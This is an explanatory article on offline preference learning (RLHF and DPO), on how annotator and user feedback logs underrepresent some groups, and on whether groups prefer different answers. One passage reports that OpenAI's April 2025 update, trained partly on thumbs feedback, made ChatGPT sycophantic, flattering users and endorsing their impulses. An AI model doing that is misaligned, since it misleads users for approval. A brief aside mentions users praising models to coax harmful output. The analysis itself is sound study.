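# Underrepresented users and distribution shift in offline preference learning

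## What is offline preference learning, and where do different users enter it?

Offline preference learning tunes a language model on a log of choices between answers. Beforehand, the model has already learned from large amounts of text and, usually, from examples of good answers. Each entry in the log pairs two answers to the same prompt and marks which one somebody preferred. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. "Offline" means that the log is closed before training begins, so nobody gives new feedback as the model changes. The word comes from offline reinforcement learning, which tries to improve a decision-making system from records of past decisions, without letting the system act and observe the result.

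Such a log usually records the choices of a relatively small group of people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the usual approach as learning one set of preferences from a limited pool of annotators at one point in time, then using it to serve billions of people whose needs keep changing. How much harm this does depends on what information training uses from each logged choice.

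### One preference pair, from prompt to update

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The chatbot produces two answers, a short one giving a number of days that holds in a single US state and a longer one asking where the tenant lives. The tenant clicks on one. ChatGPT has a comparison mode like this, and *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) treats it as a source of training data. Each click adds a row with four entries: the prompt x, the two answers y₁ and y₂, and a label z for the winner. Below, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one. The model that wrote the answers is the *logging policy* (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that picks actions), and the person who clicked is the *rater*. The standard row has no entry for who the rater was.

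To learn from clicks, a developer has to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula uses the same reward function for every rater. If 88% of raters pick the short answer about rent, the fitted gap is 2, whether every rater leans towards it or 88% strongly prefer it and the other 12% just as strongly prefer the alternative. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports a result that identifying hidden types of rater takes rankings of three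 or more answers, because pairwise choices alone are not enough.

The older route from log to model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has two steps. A separate network, the *reward model*, first learns to predict the choices by minimising

L_R = − average over the log of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This loss is small when the preferred answers get much higher scores than the rejected ones. The language model π then practises against the reward model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that it answers x with y. Training looks for the π that maximises

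average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π itself writes the answers y. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the new model's own answers, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: a reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

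The objective's exact solution gives each answer a new probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). A reward gap of 1 therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. When the penalty is weak (small β), a modest preference in the logged data can make the model almost certain to give the preferred answer.

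Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns this solution around. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the model: it equals β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels, and Rafailov and colleagues could drop the separate reward model and fit the language model to the log directly:

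L_DPO = − average over the log of log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the preferred answer's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's. For the tenant's pair, an update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the other, and it is stronger the worse the model ranks them. The strength is one half for every pair at the start, when π and π_ref are identical. It then falls towards zero for pairs that the model learns to rank correctly and rises towards one for pairs it ranks the wrong way round.

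Values of β are hard to compare between papers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a Swiss open model, reports a β of 0.1 in one DPO stage and 25 in another, where the loss was adjusted for answer length. Some authors also use β for the reciprocal, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.

### Fresh answers and fresh feedback

In plain DPO, the model generates no answers during training, but in online methods it does, and these methods differ in how up to date the answers are. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies how many training steps pass before the model generating the answers gets the latest weights, with one step as the fully online case. Training on answers from a more recent version of the model tends to help. The Apertus team ran offline and online DPO from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. On IFEval, which checks whether answers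 follow instructions, offline DPO left the score almost unchanged (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1. More recent answers were probably not the only reason for the gap, because the team's offline pairs came from a pool of 24 other models and a different judge.

None of this brings in new people. In Apertus's online stage, another language model judged the answers. In ordinary RLHF, the model writes new answers, but a reward model, fitted once to the old log, scores them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) asks why online methods do better than offline ones when both start from the same preference pairs, so a group missing from those pairs is missing from both. Fresh answers can improve *coverage*, which is how far the data contain the prompts and answers that the trained model will receive or produce.

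Many current logs have no human raters. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for the open model OLMo 3 include 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and another 125,000 from a heuristic. The Apertus team kept the prompts of an existing dataset and discarded its answers and labels. Users can still enter such a log through the prompts, but the labels reflect one judge's preferences instead of theirs.

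### Four populations

Where people do supply the labels, the person who writes a prompt and the person who rates the answers may be strangers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The prompts came from customers, most of them admitted from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the labels without seeing the context in which an answer would appear. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. The paper acknowledges that this group does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

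Four populations need keeping apart:

- everyone the model should serve, including people who do not use it yet;
- its current users;
- the users who give feedback;
- paid annotators, who work to a developer's written guidelines.

Few users give feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, and that these reactions clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. They used these reactions because they doubted that annotators' judgments match what ordinary users care about. Cai and Li see a trade-off, because users know best what they wanted from their own question, but nobody checks whether they clicked carefully.

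A group's *training share*, p_g, is its fraction of the logged pairs. If one person asks and another rates, the pair belongs to the rater's group. A group's *target share*, q_g, is its fraction of the people the model should serve. A developer can calculate p_g from a log that identifies groups, but not q_g, which depends on a decision about whom the model is for. A group is *underrepresented* if its p_g is well below its q_g, even if the group is a majority of the population.

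### Three ways a log can differ from the people served

A row of the log comes about in three stages, and Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write its probability as a product with a factor for each:

P(row) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(z | x, y₁, y₂)

Each factor can differ between the log and the world. A *prompt shift* is a difference in who asks what. For example, tenants in one country may fill the log with questions about their law, while tenants elsewhere ask about theirs. In a *response shift*, the prompts stay the same but the answers differ, as when the log contains only an older model's answers, none of which included a question about where the tenant lived. In a *rater shift*, the prompts and answers stay the same but different people's preferences label them. A tenant in that one US state may well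 prefer the short answer, and a tenant in Nairobi the long one.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) gives each group its own version of the three factors and treats the mix of groups as another source of shift. This seems right, since a change in the mix can change all three factors at once. The method guards against changes in the mix, the prompts and the labels. It holds the response factor fixed because the pairs in an offline log cannot change, even though the deployed model will write its own answers.

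Experiments can test these shifts separately. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers throughout. In a separate test, it changed which models wrote the answers. The reward implied by a DPO-trained model did worse than an explicit reward model under both changes. Neither test used a different group of labellers, which is the shift that matters most for a group whose tastes differ from the majority's.

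### A log of 10,000 pairs

Suppose a log contains 10,000 preference pairs, 9,500 from group A and 500 from group B, so their training shares are 0.95 and 0.05. If B also makes up 5% of the people the model should serve, it is small but not underrepresented. If B makes up 30% of those people, it is underrepresented in the log by a factor of six.

Both L_R and L_DPO are averages over rows, and sorting the rows by group does not change an average. So the pooled loss is a sum of group losses, each weighted by its training share:

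L = Σ p_g · L_g = 0.95 · L_A + 0.05 · L_B

where L_g is the average loss on group g's own pairs. The loss for the people served would have q_g in place of p_g, and importance weights are an attempt to make that swap. The two can disagree about whether a change is an improvement. Say an update lowers L_A by 0.01 and raises L_B by 0.15. The pooled loss falls by 0.002, so training favours the update. With target shares of 0.70 and 0.30, the loss rises by 0.038. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from this problem: a single reward model fitted to everyone's pairs can generalise poorly for particular groups, because their data are scarce or because their preferences are harder to learn.

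A group's influence on training can differ from its share of the loss, though, because DPO updates are stronger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. If the strength has fallen to 0.1 for each of A's pairs and is 0.9 for each of B's, then B's 500 pairs supply 450 of the total update strength of 1,400, or about a third. A small group with unusual preferences can therefore have more influence than its size suggests, at least while the model keeps ranking its pairs wrongly.

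*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that how often each comparison occurs can matter even with unlimited, error-free data. When the model is flexible enough to express the reward behind the choices, DPO finds that reward whatever the mix of comparisons. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, and DPO then reaches a compromise weighted by how often each comparison occurs. The paper gives an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter that favours the first answer at the expense of the second, or the reverse. If most logged comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO favours the first, and the second, which is the best, becomes *less* likely than before training. Everyone in the example has the same preferences,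 so a group can lose out merely because the comparisons that matter to it are rare. The proof assumes a large β, which keeps the model close to its reference, and does not establish how often this happens in practice.

### Three senses of "served well"

A low L_B means that the model ranks B's logged pairs as B's raters did. This is evidence about one kind of good service, *answers the group prefers*, which a developer can also measure by letting members of B choose between models. A low L_B does not establish that the group gets *answers that are correct and usable*. For example, a tenant who asks about a notice period needs the one that applies where they live, in a language they read. On questions with no simply correct answer, such as whether the state should cap rents, a group may want *answers that reflect its opinions*.

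Users' preferences can diverge from correctness, as an OpenAI model update showed publicly in April 2025. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as a reward signal, alongside other changes, and the updated model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and liked by users as separate questions, and reports that the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Han and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they trained a model on Love reactions. Their most aggressive training raised the rate of these reactions by 28% in a live test, but the model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

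A model can reflect a group's opinions by expressing them unprompted or by being able to express them on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism against collectivism. The trained side soon dominated the models' default answers. With more training, the models also got worse at answering from the other side when told to, largely because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. Most of these runs used entirely one-sided data, so they show that a group can lose both kinds of representation, but not how much of either it would lose under a 95/5 log.

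## Whose feedback ends up in the data?

Surveys of the paid annotators for several early assistants show roughly who they were. Much less is public about the users whose clicks and messages now enter training. Working out who these users might be requires combining surveys of chatbot use, companies' data policies and studies of chat logs.

### Annotators in the early 2020s

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT were mostly young graduates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that 22% of those surveyed were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The survey probably had only 18 or 19 respondents, since its percentages move in steps of about five points and 19 contractors answered a companion survey about job satisfaction. With so few respondents, the 5% who were Zimbabwean were probably one person.

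Anthropic's early assistant relied on a different workforce. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) surveyed two groups of crowdworkers. "Select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks, while general workers mostly tried to provoke the model into harmful answers.

| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic select workers | Anthropic general workers |
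|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 65 or older | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |

People over 65 are almost absent from all three columns. Only two of Anthropic's 143 respondents were Hispanic, although Hispanic people make up about a fifth of the US population.

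These are shares of people, which can differ greatly from the groups' shares of the training data. At an early stage, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. The demographic survey was anonymous, so its answers cannot be matched to the comparisons, and p_g is unknown even for this unusually well-documented dataset.

Anthropic's recruitment also narrowed the pool. The team invited only US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, after informal checks suggested that international workers produced poorer data. It then picked the select workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, guessing that people who write well also judge answers well. That guess may be right, but this way of selecting workers probably favours educated, fluent writers of English. The team also left out comparisons in which the worker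 expressed only the weakest preference.

OpenAI checked whether its contractors' preferences were peculiar to them. It divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. A separate set of labellers, who had supplied no training data, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. Both results suggest that the preferences were not just individual quirks. However, the new labellers came from the same vendors, so the test could not detect a preference shared by the whole workforce but not by, say, American pensioners.

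Other projects published similar surveys and caveats. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the labellers were more likely to be White and American. The paper argues that a model's labellers should include members of the groups it will affect. *LaMDA* (2022), on a Google dialogue model, reports that 4% of the US crowdworkers who judged safety were 65 or older, and acknowledges that the crowdworkers may not reflect the model's users.

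### What laboratories disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the indicators and the set of companies had also changed. Training data was among the most opaque topics. One indicator covers how companies pay the people who generate data, where those people are and what labour protections they have. No indicator covers their age, ethnicity or education, so a company could score full marks without disclosing most of the information in the table above.

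The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the contents. It adds that training may also include chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons, and data from employees' use of internal models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings, and that vendors and experienced professionals create further data. Neither summary describes the demographics of the people who rated answers. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one.

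### Public chat logs and arena votes

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies two public logs of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. WildChat comes from a service that offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the conversations, and it is closer to everyday use. Arena visitors come largely to test models, and their conversations are shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

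Neither log is a sample from a known population, because people chose to visit. We don't know what share of the training data comes from each age, ethnic or income group. A million votes could include 2% from people over 65 or 20%, and we couldn't tell which from the votes. Knowing users' language or location, where a log records it, isn't enough to work out these shares either. A few research datasets, including PRISM, HUMAINE and Community Alignment, collect information about the people making the choices.

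### Who is there to give feedback

Before anyone can click a button in a chatbot, they have to use one. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 US adults that February, in which 51% said they never use chatbots. The share rises steeply with age:

| Age | Never use chatbots |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 34% |
| 30–49 | 39% |
| 50–64 | 58% |
| 65 and over | 77% |

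Among people over 65, 23% use chatbots, compared with 49% of all adults, so their share of users is a little under half their share of the adult population. The survey counts occasional and daily users alike, so older people's share of conversations could be lower or higher than their share of users.

The ethnic mix of chatbot users looks quite unlike that of Anthropic's annotators. Black and Hispanic adults both use chatbots at the average rate of 49%, compared with 46% of White adults and 70% of English-speaking Asian adults. A developer that moved from paid US annotators to user feedback might therefore gain many more Hispanic raters but still get little feedback from older people.

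How serious the age gap is depends on whom the developer wants to serve. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 67% thought they were unlikely to use one in the next year. A company might reasonably leave some of these people out of its target population. It is harder to justify leaving out the 29% who said not knowing how to use one was a major reason, since a better product might help them.

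### Permission, then a click

Users also have to let the company train on their conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not by default train on data from business customers or from developers using its API. Someone who uses ChatGPT only through an employer's account may therefore be missing from the log.

In September 2025, Anthropic switched from training on individual users' conversations only if they had enabled this to being allowed to do so unless they disable it, as Open Terms Archive records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic may use conversations that users report as feedback even if those users have opted out. A log of feedback clicks can therefore include people who are missing from a log of ordinary chats. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) points out that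 people who consent to AI training may differ systematically from those who refuse. Privacy is a plausible source of such differences, since 54% of the non-users in Pew's survey cited concern about their personal information as a major reason for staying away.

Users also have to click to give feedback. Han and colleagues found a 0.1% rate for Love reactions on Meta AI. That figure covers one positive reaction in one product, so it is a poor guide to how often people use thumbs buttons or choose between two answers elsewhere.

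OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025. In a longer account, the company says this feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after launch.

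The episode concerned flattery, and OpenAI's account gives no breakdown by user group and no figure for how many answers users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to the account, OpenAI based its launch decision partly on aggregate thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. Like a pooled loss, these aggregates could improve while one group's answers got worse. OpenAI's planned remedies include an early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback, which would add another self-selected group.

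### How 15% of a population becomes 3% of a log

Small differences at each stage can multiply into a large one. Suppose a developer wants to serve 100,000 people, with 15,000 in group B and the rest in group A. All the rates below are invented.

| Stage | Rate in A | Rate in B | Left in A | Left in B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | | | 85,000 people | 15,000 people | 15.0% |
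| Use the chatbot | 60% | 30% | 51,000 people | 4,500 people | 8.1% |
| Allow training | 80% | 70% | 40,800 people | 3,150 people | 7.2% |
| Leave feedback | 5% | 4% | 2,040 people | 126 people | 5.8% |
| Usable pairs per person | 10 | 5 | 20,400 pairs | 630 pairs | 3.0% |

The first gap is similar in kind to the one between younger and older Americans in Pew's survey. The last gap could arise because members of B chat less often, or because they use the product for things that rarely prompt a click, since Love reactions cluster in particular kinds of conversation. It could also arise after the click. For example, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and a request may be unclear to a labeller only because its author writes in an unfamiliar way.

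With r₁ to r₄ as B's rate divided by A's at each stage, the calculation is

p_B / p_A = (q_B / q_A) · r₁ · r₂ · r₃ · r₄

or 15/85 × 0.5 × 0.875 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.031, which corresponds to a training share of 3%. Only the ratios matter. If both groups left feedback at a rate of 0.1%, that stage would shrink the log enormously without changing B's expected share of it. A low feedback rate is therefore no evidence of skew by itself, and a high one is no protection. To calculate the skew, a developer needs the rates for each group separately, which an overall rate like Han and colleagues' cannot supply.

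The 126 people from B are also not a random sample of the original 15,000. They use chatbots, accept the company's data terms and give feedback, and all three traits may correlate with the kinds of answers people prefer. Counting each of their pairs several times would restore B's share of the log, but it would not recover the preferences of members who are missing from it.

### Feedback without a button

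One way to collect feedback from more users is to look for it in their next messages. A tenant who is told the wrong notice period may not rate the answer but may reply, "I live in Nairobi, not California." Liu and colleagues sort such replies into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

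Feedback of this sort is far more common than clicking. The researchers labelled 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second user messages. For LMSYS they found it in 43 out of 74, but those conversations came from an earlier collection of examples known to contain feedback, so this figure does not measure how common feedback is across the site. Most of the feedback in both logs was negative.

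Implicit feedback doesn't require users to click, but they still have to reply. A tenant who reads a wrong answer and closes the window gives no feedback, and neither does one who believes the answer. People with less patience for chatbots or less knowledge of the subject may therefore be missing from the data more often.

Software then has to recognise the feedback. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this. With their best prompt, it found only 36% of the messages that human annotators had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. If the software misses indirect complaints more often than blunt ones, it will undercount groups that tend to complain politely. The published error rates cover all users together, so they don't show whether this happens.

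Even the feedback the software finds can mislead. In LMSYS, the prompts that drew praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users who were trying to talk a model into harmful behaviour and praised it to keep it going. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would give these users extra influence.

A complaint also supplies only half of a preference pair, because it criticizes one answer without providing a better one. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write replacements, either from the original prompt alone or from the prompt and the user's complaint. Training on replacements that used the complaint helped on short, human-designed test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The researchers also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of replacement for LMSYS prompts. It scored the replacement that used the complaint higher 48% of the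 time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was not. A developer who labels such pairs without giving the reward model the complaint may therefore train the language model away from what the user asked for.

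## Do different groups of people prefer different answers?

A skewed log does less damage if the people missing from it want the same answers as the people in it. Several studies have found that groups differ in their average preferences, and the largest found the clearest differences between age groups. However, a person's age, gender or ethnicity is a poor guide to which answers they will like. These findings are compatible, and which one matters more depends on how a developer wants to use the group labels.

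### Model rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

The largest of these studies is HUMAINE, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). It recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 chat models. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as reasoning and communication style. Recruitment covered 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

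To turn these choices into rankings, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups. Each chat model has a base skill, plus separate adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. The researchers then weighted the adjustments by census shares:

population skill = base skill + (1/√3) · Σ q_g · u_g

Here u_g is the adjustment for group g, q_g is the group's share of the population, and the sum runs over every age, ethnic and political group. The factor 1/√3 keeps the sum of three adjustments on the same scale as a single one. Weighting by q_g makes the general population the target, including people who never use chatbots. Because the formula only adds the adjustments, it can't represent a preference found only among, say, older Black conservatives.

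Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

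Ranks can exaggerate differences in preference. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in taste, or chance, could move one of them several places. But chance should affect the rankings for all three traits, so it probably doesn't explain why the shifts for age were about twice as large as those for the other two.

Differences in topic are a more plausible alternative explanation. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old may prefer different models because they asked about different things, and they might agree if they saw the same conversation. That would be a prompt shift rather than a rater shift, and a developer could address it by collecting more questions from older people, regardless of who rated the answers.

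In HUMAINE, 10% of the overall judgments were ties, compared with 65% of the judgments on "trust, ethics and safety". Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely bring out the differences. In either case, HUMAINE is weak evidence on whether groups disagree about safety. Ties in the overall judgments also became more common with age, rising from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. A standard preference pair cannot record a tie, so if people were forced to choose, a slightly larger share of older people's labels would be arbitrary.

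All three authors work for Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to participants, and they recruited HUMAINE's participants through it. Prolific stands to gain if developers decide they need carefully chosen raters, but the team has published the data, so others can check the analysis. HUMAINE may understate how much older people's preferences differ, because people over 55 who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age.

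### Choosing a model for other people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested what happens when one group's feedback decides which model everybody gets. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, again through Prolific. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the participant's message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", scored from 1 to 100. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values or controversial issues, so PRISM contains more contentious material than everyday chatbot use.

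The researchers used participants from the US and UK who were recruited to match each country's census. They repeatedly drew a small sample of people, chose the model with the highest average rating in that sample, and measured how well it suited everyone else. In the US data, samples of 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the population than mixed samples of 100 did. Samples of 100 White people tended to choose a better model for the population than mixed samples did, but one that left non-White people worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-White sample.

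The number of raters mattered too. Mixed samples of 10 or 20 people were more likely to pick a poor model than samples of 100. Even 100 people, drawn from the whole dataset, were too few to determine which of the top ten models was best. Some of PRISM's more striking regional results, such as Mistral 7B rising seven places among participants from Africa, may therefore be partly noise.

No single model pleased most people. The most popular model in the US sample won 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

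PRISM also offers some evidence that differences in topic do not fully explain differences in preference. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, but people from different backgrounds asked many of the same questions. Kirk and colleagues examined clusters of nearly identical prompts, including one in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Participants still differed in which models' answers they preferred.

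### Different people rating the same answers

Fixing the prompts and answers in advance isolates rater shift more cleanly. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts from a common pool. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than points on the scale.

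The researchers then trained models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White rather than Black raters' ratings raised scores by 4.7 points, and training on women's rather than men's raised them by 3.4. This is direct evidence that changing the raters can change what DPO learns, although another language model did the scoring.

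Members of the same group also often disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups they compared.

Personality may explain some of this disagreement. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) studied about 200 people, mostly British, who had completed an empathy questionnaire and compared models' advice on dilemmas such as a relative asking for money when you are short yourself. Llama 3 70B ranked fifth of nine models overall but in the top two among people with high empathy scores. People with low scores ranked Qwen1.5-110B in the top two. Raters described Llama's advice as emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations, compared with 58%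 for Qwen's.

The same study reports a gap of up to seven places between Qwen's ranks in the UK and the US, but this result is much less reliable. Only 26 participants were American, and with roughly six comparisons each, they supplied about 160 in total to rank nine models. The paper links the gap to greater empathy among British participants, but the Americans have higher empathy scores in its table.

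### The ecological fallacy

Suppose everyone in groups A and B has a score from 0 to 100 for how much they like long answers, and anyone above 50 prefers a long answer to a short one. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the average is 55 in A and 45 in B. With a few hundred people per group, a researcher would easily detect the difference and could truthfully report that A prefers long answers and B prefers short ones.

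But about 40% of A prefers short answers, and about 40% of B prefers long ones. If the groups are equally large, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) splits as follows:

total variance = within groups + between groups = 20² + 5² = 425

The between-group part is 25, or about 6% of the total. Someone who guesses a person's preference from their group will be right 60% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss.

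Assuming that an individual shares their group's average preference is an example of the *ecological fallacy*. This mistake would be easy to make with Wang and colleagues' empathy scores. Women averaged 3.00 out of 5 for understanding other people's perspectives and men averaged 2.87, a statistically significant difference. But the standard deviation within each gender was 0.43, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man only about 58% of the time.

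*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual ratings. It used data from 5,002 Americans who had judged whether online comments were toxic. The basic model had a separate component for each person. The researchers added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation, then repeated the experiment with people randomly shuffled between groups. Predictions were no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones. For example, the model's average score for predicting women's ratings was 62.3 out of 100 with the real gender groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones.

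That model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so group membership could add little. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for people whose ratings their model had never seen. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 American raters had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Besides the text, some versions received the rater's age, gender, race and education, some an ID number, and some both.

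For raters who appeared in the training data, demographic attributes improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using ID numbers alone. For new raters, attributes barely helped.

The researchers suspected that the model was using the attributes to recognise individuals. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The results fit this explanation. The gains were largest for raters with a unique combination of attributes and small for those with a common one. A developer who saw only the improvement for known raters could easily have concluded that the model had learned how Hispanic women or graduates tend to judge text.

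Measurements of how much people's traits explain their ratings give similar results. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. The prompts were deliberately chosen to range from harmless to dangerous, which limits the share of variance that differences between raters could explain. Even so, 6.9% is less than a tenth of the variance that the prompt features left unexplained.

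*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three language models with those of human raters in four datasets. The estimated chance that a model agreed with a rater was between 46% and 55% for every group. The models agreed more with White raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters in one of the toxicity datasets. The amount of disagreement among the human raters predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them far better than the rater's group did. The study put all non-White raters into one category, which could hide differences between, say, Black and Asian raters.

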